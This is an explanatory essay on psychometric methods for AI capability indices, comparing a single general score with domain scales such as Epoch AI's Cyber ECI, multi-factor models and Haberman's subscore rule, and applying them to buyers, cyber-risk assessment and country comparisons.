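
The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI can't derive a cybersecurity score from it. For its Cyber ECI, it first builds a new scale by fitting the general benchmarks and 34 cybersecurity benchmarks together by least squares. It then keeps the resulting difficulties and slopes and re-estimates each model's ability from its cybersecurity scores alone, just as it uses only mathematics scores for the mathematics index.

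The joint fit probably leans toward cybersecurity. If its general part contains the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, more than a third of its benchmarks test cybersecurity. The general scores that Epoch AI shows beside the Cyber ECI come from the published index, not this fit. A gap between a model's general score and its Cyber ECI therefore reflects both the model's strengths and the difference between the scales.

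The general benchmarks are useful in the joint fit because cybersecurity tests have few models in common. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the first version of the index, which used about fifteen benchmarks, with results from public leaderboards and developers' own reports. OpenAI, for example, reports its own models' results on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. A cybersecurity-only fit could connect these results to other companies' models only through OpenAI models that had also taken shared tests such as Cybench. The joint fit can also connect them through OpenAI models' scores in other subjects.

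A joint fit across all benchmarks can hide a developer's specialisation. Suppose all of a developer's models are five points better at cybersecurity than at other things, and no other developer's models take its private cybersecurity test. If the models' other scores mostly determine their estimated ability in the joint fit, the private test will look about five points too easy. Using that difficulty to convert the models' test scores into cybersecurity ability then removes the five-point advantage. The error is smaller when developers share some cybersecurity tests, and a cybersecurity-only fit with enough shared tests would avoid it.

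Some of the tests count a success only on the first attempt, while others count one success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Allowing more attempts makes a test easier, but models can still be compared if they all get the same number. OpenAI changed the setup of its hacking exercises between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. This avoids mixing results from different setups, but it also removes a benchmark that could have linked older and newer OpenAI models.

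ExploitGym is a set of 898 known software flaws, and its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

The six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity mentioned earlier comes from a comparison on the Cyber ECI between closed models and GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag is a difference in dates, so it doesn't matter whether a point on the cybersecurity scale equals a point on the general scale. But the scale must rank GLM-5.3 and the closed models in the right order, which depends on the tests that link them.

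### Why people and AI models don't fit on one scale

Reading off subject scores and linking each subject separately both require someone to sort the benchmarks by subject first. The third method estimates several abilities at once from all the scores. It is most clearly needed when the test takers include people.

Science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people with or working toward PhDs in other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, with good scores on GPQA Diamond and poor ones on ARC-AGI. A one-ability scale can't represent both patterns. If it places the graduates above a model because of their puzzle scores, it also predicts that they will beat the model on the science questions.

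The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' index as if they were AI models. With all the benchmarks included, the average person ranked above experts with PhDs. Most of the scores for average people came from common-sense tests and puzzles on which AI models had done badly, so doing well on them placed people high on the scale. Skilled non-experts had mostly taken hard science tests, on which they did badly.

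The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests and puzzles. This put the human groups in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled non-experts at 1.54 and domain experts at 2.54. GPT-5 scored 2.81. But the removed benchmarks included tasks on which people were far ahead of AI, so GPT-5's lead over the experts applies only to the technical and scientific tests that remained.

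Missing scores were also part of the problem. In another experiment, the lab kept all the benchmarks and filled in some of the missing human scores with estimates. Most expert groups moved back above the average person, though the average person still ranked too high. Most groups had only two to four real scores, and few had taken both easy and hard tests. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell how much of the strange ranking came from a second ability rather than from missing scores.

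### Four abilities in one formula

The four-axis version of the Epoch index from 2026 keeps all the benchmarks and gives each test taker four abilities. Its formula is

expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄ − D)

Here g is the score that guessing would earn, each f is one of the test taker's abilities, each λ is the benchmark's loading on that ability, which is always positive, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Like Reckase's additive formula, this one is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. On a benchmark that loads equally on two abilities, a test taker with abilities of 3 and −1 has the same expected score as one with 1 and 1.

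A *non-compensatory* formula multiplies together a separate curve for each ability, such as σ(f₁) · σ(f₂). The balanced test taker has an expected score of 0.73 × 0.73 = 53%, and the uneven one 0.95 × 0.27 = 26%. The index's makers tried a formula of this kind, but their software did not converge on a solution. An intermediate version, which adds interactions between abilities to the sum, worked only under heavy restrictions and made worse predictions. These failures may be due more to the shortage of data than to how AI abilities combine.

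Even the compensatory formula doesn't determine a unique set of abilities. Suppose benchmark A tests only coding, and benchmark B tests coding and knowledge equally. An analyst could define a new ability as coding plus knowledge and describe B as a pure test of it. No loading would be negative, and every predicted score would be the same. The analyst would need other benchmarks, such as a pure knowledge test, or outside assumptions to rule out one of the descriptions.

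The four-axis model has little data with which to do this. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found two different sets of abilities. The makers therefore added two assumptions about order:

- More expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members. For example, domain experts can't rank below skilled non-experts. The size of the gap is left open.
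- Each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the one before, especially after a long gap. The scores can overrule this assumption.

The next table shows how each choice affected the results. The makers hid one score at a time and measured the probability the fit gave to the real value. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the leave-one-out score, shown relative to the final version. Lower values mean worse predictions.

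| Version | Different sets of abilities found | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Four abilities, no ordering assumptions | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four abilities, people ordered | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Using several abilities instead of one accounts for most of the improvement, since even the version without ordering assumptions does much better than the one-ability version. Ordering the groups of people didn't improve predictions. The assumption about model families did, and it also led the runs to produce the same set of abilities.

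The gain of 1,000 probably exaggerates the need for four abilities when all the test takers are AI models. The one-ability version had to fit people as well as AI models on all the benchmarks, including the puzzles that make a single scale fail. The data also list each model's reasoning settings as separate test takers. When one score is hidden, a nearly identical version of the same model may still have a score on that benchmark, which makes prediction easier. A better test of whether AI models need separate scales would leave out people and hide the scores of all versions of a model together.

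### What the four axes measure

The makers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a test of visual physics |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA and FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro |
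| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older question-answering tests |

These axes don't match Epoch AI's subjects. FrontierMath shares an axis with chemistry and biology, and SWE-Bench Pro shares one with other long tasks, so the model has no separate scale for mathematics or software.

The Legacy QA axis may reflect the age of the tests as much as an ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024, so newer models' positions on it come mostly from the assumption that each release improves on the last. The forecasts exclude Legacy QA for this reason.

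The other axes are also somewhat uncertain. Four of the ten final runs produced the same abilities as the other six but different positions for some test takers. In those four runs, the groups of people were on average 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence, and 18 older or smaller AI models also had different positions on the agentic axis. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well. The best AI models of August 2026 were probably above the average person on Fluid Intelligence in the six runs, but below that level in the other four. More scores for the same people on both puzzles and agentic tasks would help to decide between the two sets of positions.

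Fitting the abilities together doesn't give them a common unit either. However, they can be compared by estimating when AI models passed domain experts on each axis. This comparison doesn't need a common unit because it depends only on whether the models rank above or below the experts, but it can be no more accurate than the estimates of where the experts fall on each axis.

### Fixing the abilities in advance

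Another way to constrain the formula is to decide beforehand which abilities each question needs. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics, with 41 AI models and 35 abilities, such as algebra, geometry and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it needs, and experts reviewed the list of abilities and checked a tenth of the labels. Each question was then used to estimate only the abilities on its label.

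The method needs many questions for each ability, because estimates were unstable for abilities with fewer than ten. Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in each of the three benchmarks the team used. For 14 of these, estimates from any two benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5. These correlations are encouraging, but a general factor alone could produce them, because a strong model would rank high in both algebra and geometry on every benchmark. The evidence for separate abilities would be stronger if models' algebra estimates from one benchmark predicted their algebra estimates from another more accurately than their geometry estimates did.

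The labels also make errors harder to notice. If a question labelled as algebra mainly tests careful reading, the fit will treat reading skill as algebra.

### A general ability with smaller ones beside it

The bifactor model offers a compromise between one scale and several unrelated ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses a modified version:

chance of a right answer = σ(α(G + k₁f₁ + k₂f₂ + k₃f₃ − D))

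G is general ability, which affects every question equally apart from the slope α. The three smaller abilities affect each question according to its loadings k. The fit estimates these smaller abilities from the answers instead of giving each benchmark its own factor. It also rewards predictions that would still be accurate with G alone, which keeps the smaller abilities from explaining too much when data are scarce.

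A smaller ability in this formula is only part of a model's score in a subject. Suppose the first one represents coding. A model with a general ability of 2 and a coding value of 0.5 has a total of 2.5 on a coding question with a loading of 1. A second model with a general ability of 3 and a coding value of −0.3 has a total of 2.7, so it is better at coding despite its lower coding value. A useful coding scale would report the total, because the coding value alone shows only how specialised a model is.

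The study had far better data for this than the four-axis index did, because all 65 models had answered all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, the team fitted the formula to 55 models, then estimated the abilities of the other ten from a few answers and predicted their scores on tasks not used in those estimates. With well-chosen questions, 16 answers were enough to predict scores on 112 such tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

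The several-ability formula predicted unseen tasks better than a one-ability formula, and its advantage grew as the answers came from more kinds of task. The difference was much smaller on new questions from tasks a model had already taken. When the team chose all the questions in advance, the one-ability formula did about as well until there were more than 32 answers. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested the results apply to them too.

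## When are separate scales better than one?

When models have few scores, a single scale has a clear advantage because it uses every score, whatever the subject. It can also compare two models that share no coding benchmark if other benchmarks connect them. A separate coding scale leaves out most of those scores. Suppose a model has seven equally noisy scores, two of them for coding. The random error in its estimate on the coding scale is then √(7/2) ≈ 1.9 times the error in its estimate on the single scale. A separate scale is worth having if the ability it measures differs enough from what the single scale measures to make up for the extra noise.

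### What one number can predict

A general index can predict results in a subject better than a benchmark from that subject does. The index built by Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and tested its predictions on the rest.

Among the single benchmarks, GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, even though it tests software work, like most of METR's tasks.

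Six single benchmarks correlated more strongly with METR than the index did, including FrontierMath at 0.97. But each of the six had at most 13 models in common with METR, about half as many as the index had, and high correlations arise by chance more easily in small samples. The index's result is also rough, because its test used only about ten models, 40% of roughly 26. The models also came from several generations, so general progress probably accounts for much of the agreement.

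A single general score works less well than separate scales when a decision depends on one ability and the models have uneven strengths. A general score of 150 can belong to a model that scores 150 in everything or to one that scores 160 in coding and 140 in knowledge, so someone buying a coding tool would miss a ten-point difference in coding. A single score also hides differences in the rate of progress. If coding improves by 15 points a year and knowledge by 5, a general score that rises by 10 doesn't show how fast either ability is improving.

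### Haberman's rule for subscores

Exam boards face the same choice when candidates ask for a *subscore*, a score for one part of a test. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a subscore only if it estimates a person's true score on that part with lower mean squared error than the total score does. The true score is the average the person would get on that part over many equivalent versions of the test.

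Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the calculation. A score's *reliability* is the correlation between results on two equivalent versions of the test. It also equals the share of the variance in true scores that the score explains. The two shares to compare are

explained by the subject score = r_s

explained by the total = ρ² × r_t

Here r_s and r_t are the reliabilities of the subject score and the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subject score and the true total. The total is an imperfect estimate of the true subject score because it contains some noise and measures something somewhat different. The subject score measures the intended ability, but usually with more noise.

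Suppose a subject score has a reliability of 0.80 and the total has a reliability of 0.95.

| Correlation between true scores | Explained by the total | Explained by the subject score | Report the subject score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90² × 0.95 = 0.77 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.80 | No |

The subject score passes if the correlation is below about 0.92. With a little more than twice as many questions of the same kind, its reliability would rise to 0.90, and it would pass even at a correlation of 0.95.

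Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore worth reporting, though several of those 16 reported subscores anyway. A simulation in the same survey suggested that a subscore is worth reporting only if it has about 20 questions and its noise-corrected correlation with the other subscores is below about 0.85.

The module's main example is an exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The last column below shows Haberman's suggested alternative, a weighted average of the subject score and the total.

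| Subject | Explained by the subject score | Explained by the total | Explained by the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Social studies | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Science | 72% | 79% | 83% |

Only the mathematics score passes, but a weighted average of the subject score and the total gives the most accurate estimate of the true score in every subject. For example, an imaginary candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the mean is 19.4, and has a nearly average total. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the weighted average.

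Subscores based on few questions can mislead. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar versions, with ten questions per subject. On one version, 384 candidates looked strong in mathematics and weak in science, but only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on either of the other versions. Of the 373 candidates with the opposite pattern, only about half did better in science on another version. An AI model with only two coding scores could look like a coding specialist on similarly weak evidence.

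An index maker can estimate a subscore's value before building it. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, used simulations to derive a shortcut:

value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

A ratio above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. The correlation is between the subscore and the rest of the test, corrected for noise. If the subscore has a reliability of 0.80, this correlation has to be below about 0.83 for the ratio to exceed 1. The limit is lower than the 0.92 above because the rest of the test excludes the subject's own questions. On two medical and public health exams, the shortcut gave the same decisions as the full calculation for all 12 subscores.

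### What is doubtful about the rule for AI models?

The rule depends on reliability, which depends on what counts as an equivalent version of an AI test, and that is unclear. If a model solves half of 500 coding tasks, its score would typically change by about 2 percentage points on another 500 tasks of the same kind, so the benchmark looks very reliable when the equivalent version is more of the same tasks. A different coding benchmark, with longer tasks or another programming language, might place the model ten index points higher or lower. For someone who cares about coding in general, that difference is also error, which lowers the reliability considerably.

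Whether separate scales are better also depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose the typical error is 4 index points for a coding score and 2 for the general score, and that a model's coding ability typically differs from its general ability by 3 points, regardless of how capable the model is.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of general ability | Coding variance explained by the coding score | By the general score |
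|---|---|---|---|
| Several generations | 10 points | 87% | 88% |
| Current leading models | 3 points | 53% | 35% |

The general score is slightly more accurate than the coding score across several generations of models, but clearly less accurate among the leading models, where neither is very accurate. An analyst who applied the rule to every model since 2023 could therefore reject a coding scale that would help a buyer choose among today's leading models.

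With few models, the estimate of the correlation is also imprecise. If 20 models give an estimate of 0.92, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.97, which is too wide to settle the worked example above. Correcting for noise widens the interval further, as does including near-copies of the same model. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how standard statistical tests can check whether a subscore's advantage is real. With so few AI models, such a test will often be inconclusive, which does not show that a separate scale has no value.

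### Checks that an index maker can run

**Refitting without one domain** shows how much a ranking or trend depends on that domain. An analyst could remove every coding benchmark, refit the index and record which models rise or fall. Removing any benchmarks makes the scores noisier, so the analyst should compare the result with many refits that each remove the same number of benchmarks at random. If a model drops three points without coding, but drops at least that much in a third of the random refits, the result is only weak evidence that coding had raised its score.

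Removing the coding benchmarks can also change the set of models. A model with five scores, two of them for coding, would have only three left, below the index's minimum of four. The comparison should therefore cover only models that qualify in both fits. The analyst also shouldn't anchor the scale to two specialised models, because a change in the distance between them would move every other score.

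**Relinking through a different bridge** tests for linking bias more directly. The analyst estimates the gap between two generations of models twice, once through a knowledge benchmark and once through a coding benchmark. Suppose each benchmark was run on three old and three new models, and a single benchmark places a model with a typical error of 4 index points. The standard error is then 3.3 points for each estimated gap and 4.6 points for the difference between them. The two estimates would have to differ by about nine points, or nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

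Comparing residuals by developer can reveal specialisation, as it did for Claude and Gemini models. But with eight developers and five subjects there are 40 averages, and about two of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Several versions of one model may also share the same quirk. Small average residuals can be misleading too, because if nearly all the scores on a benchmark come from one developer, the residuals will average about zero however specialised its models are.

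Comparing how well one factor and several factors predict scores on hidden benchmarks shows whether the extra factors carry useful information. Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a new benchmark run both this test and a factor analysis. A benchmark that passes both adds a new ability to the set. One that passes only the prediction test shares some structure with the others beyond general capability, and one that passes neither is mostly another measure of general progress.

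The result depends heavily on which single number the analyst compares against. In Zhu's data, three factors predicted the hidden economic scores only slightly better than the average of the other benchmarks did. The first factor alone explained 11% of the variance, so comparing against it instead would make the advantage of using three factors look very large. With few models, the analyst should also hide all versions of a model together.

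### A long-run trend

A single index is useful for a chart of AI progress over several years because few benchmarks in any one subject cover the whole range. Haberman's rule will usually favour the general score here too, since models from different years differ so much in ability.

But the rule can't detect different rates of progress. If coding rises by exactly 15 points whenever the general index rises by 10, the two are perfectly correlated, so a separate coding score adds nothing to the ranking, but it would show that coding is improving 50% faster. The right way to check a trend is therefore to refit the scale without one domain and to link the benchmarks through different bridges.

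Subject trends need their own links because Epoch AI's subject scores all rise at the general pace. A chart could show the general index, with constant weights, next to separately linked trends for mathematics and coding. If a subject has too few shared models, it is better to leave a gap in its line than to fill it from the general index.

### Buying a coding model

Subject scores are most useful for comparing a few leading models of similar age, which is what a buyer usually does. Using a subject score instead of a general one can change which model ranks higher. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it on software.

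Even a software score covers work that a particular buyer may not need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes more tailored indices for six fields, including law, finance and engineering. The company weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's tasks. Using tools across business applications counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the legal index, while field knowledge counts for 25% and 30% respectively.

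Suppose model A is 20 points better than model B at using these tools, 20 points worse in both fields of knowledge, and equal in everything else. A then leads by 2 points for strategy and operations, while B leads by 5 points for law. The weights are public, so buyers can change them, and they may need to, because how often something comes up is an imperfect guide to how much it matters. For example, inventing a court case in a legal brief may be rare but very harmful.

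A large enough trial on the buyer's own tasks is the best evidence. If each model is tested on a different set of 50 tasks, success rates of 60% and 70% differ by about one standard error. Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, and a published software score can help when the trial is small.

### One dangerous capability

General scores are least suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous in a particular way. How well a model writes or does mathematics shouldn't affect the assessment of whether it has a serious ability to break into computers. AI developers already assess this risk separately. In a report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, discusses how firms specify the level of cyber capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A model's position relative to other models doesn't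 show whether it has reached such a level.

Even a cybersecurity scale may be too broad. In June 2026, Epoch AI used its Cyber ECI to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks behind this estimate test *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. No benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models measured their ability to find flaws in source code.

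The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. After companies began using the model to check their software, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so part of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

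An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, so averaging the two skills can be misleading. Suppose one model finds a usable flaw in 80% of targets but can exploit only 10% of the flaws it finds, so it succeeds against 8% of targets. A model that scores 45% on both skills has the same average but succeeds against about 20%.

Long cyberattacks require planning as well as hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports separate results for short tasks and for simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI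 also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Haberman's rule is a poor guide here because it treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful. Missing a dangerous ability can do much more harm than a false alarm. A noisy cybersecurity score may therefore be worth reporting even if it fails the rule, as long as its uncertainty is reported too.

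### Comparing countries

The lag between two countries' models often differs by subject. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the same model matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cybersecurity.

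A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in dates. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American evaluation, while top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the evaluation. Converting the difference to months requires results from older American models on the same tests. The cyber scores also don't measure the gap in science or mathematics.

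A government may still want an overall figure for export controls or industrial policy. It should then also have the lag for each domain, because a country can be level in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity. The comparison should use the same kind of model for both countries. AISI compares downloadable models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, although the two leading downloadable models it tested were both Chinese.

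### One number with domain scores beside it

An index maker can publish a general score alongside the domain scores and show how the general score changes under other reasonable weights. The table below illustrates this with CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It uses the relative odds from the earlier comparison, where a value above 1 means that the American model did better. The weight of each of the five domains varies between 10% and 40%.

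| Weights | Opus 4.6's relative odds | GPT-5.5's relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Most favourable to DeepSeek | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| Most favourable to the American model | 1.6 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.5 is well ahead under any of these weights, but the order of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on which weights are used. The limits of 10% and 40% are a judgement, and wider limits would give wider ranges. These ranges are separate from statistical uncertainty, because they would remain even if every score were exact.

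For reporting domain scores, Haberman's weighted average of the subject score and the total is often better than either one alone. If the total in the worked example comes only from other subjects, so that its errors are independent, the weighted average explains 88% of the variance when the correlation is 0.90 and 91% when it is 0.95. It therefore improves on the total even where the subject score fails the rule.

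The drawback is that the average pulls unusual models' scores toward their general level. With the errors assumed earlier for leading models, a model at 150 in general and 160 in coding would get a combined coding score of about 154. This adjustment is sensible if the high score is partly luck, but it understates the coding ability of a model that really does specialize in coding. For a dangerous capability, showing the unadjusted score too is safer.

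One objection to publishing several scales is that developers will advertise whichever one ranks their models highest. If three companies' models are equally good and five scales have independent errors, each company has a 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87% chance of leading on at least one scale, compared with 33% on a single scale. Errors shared between scales would lower this chance, but it would still be above 33%.

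With separate scales, a company can publicize only the ones it leads on. Whoever selects the benchmarks and weights for a single index can also favor a particular company, and readers are less likely to notice. The index maker can limit both problems by fixing the list of scales and their weights before seeing the results, and by publishing every scale each time. Haberman's rule also helps by screening out scales that are mostly noise, where a company is most likely to lead by luck.
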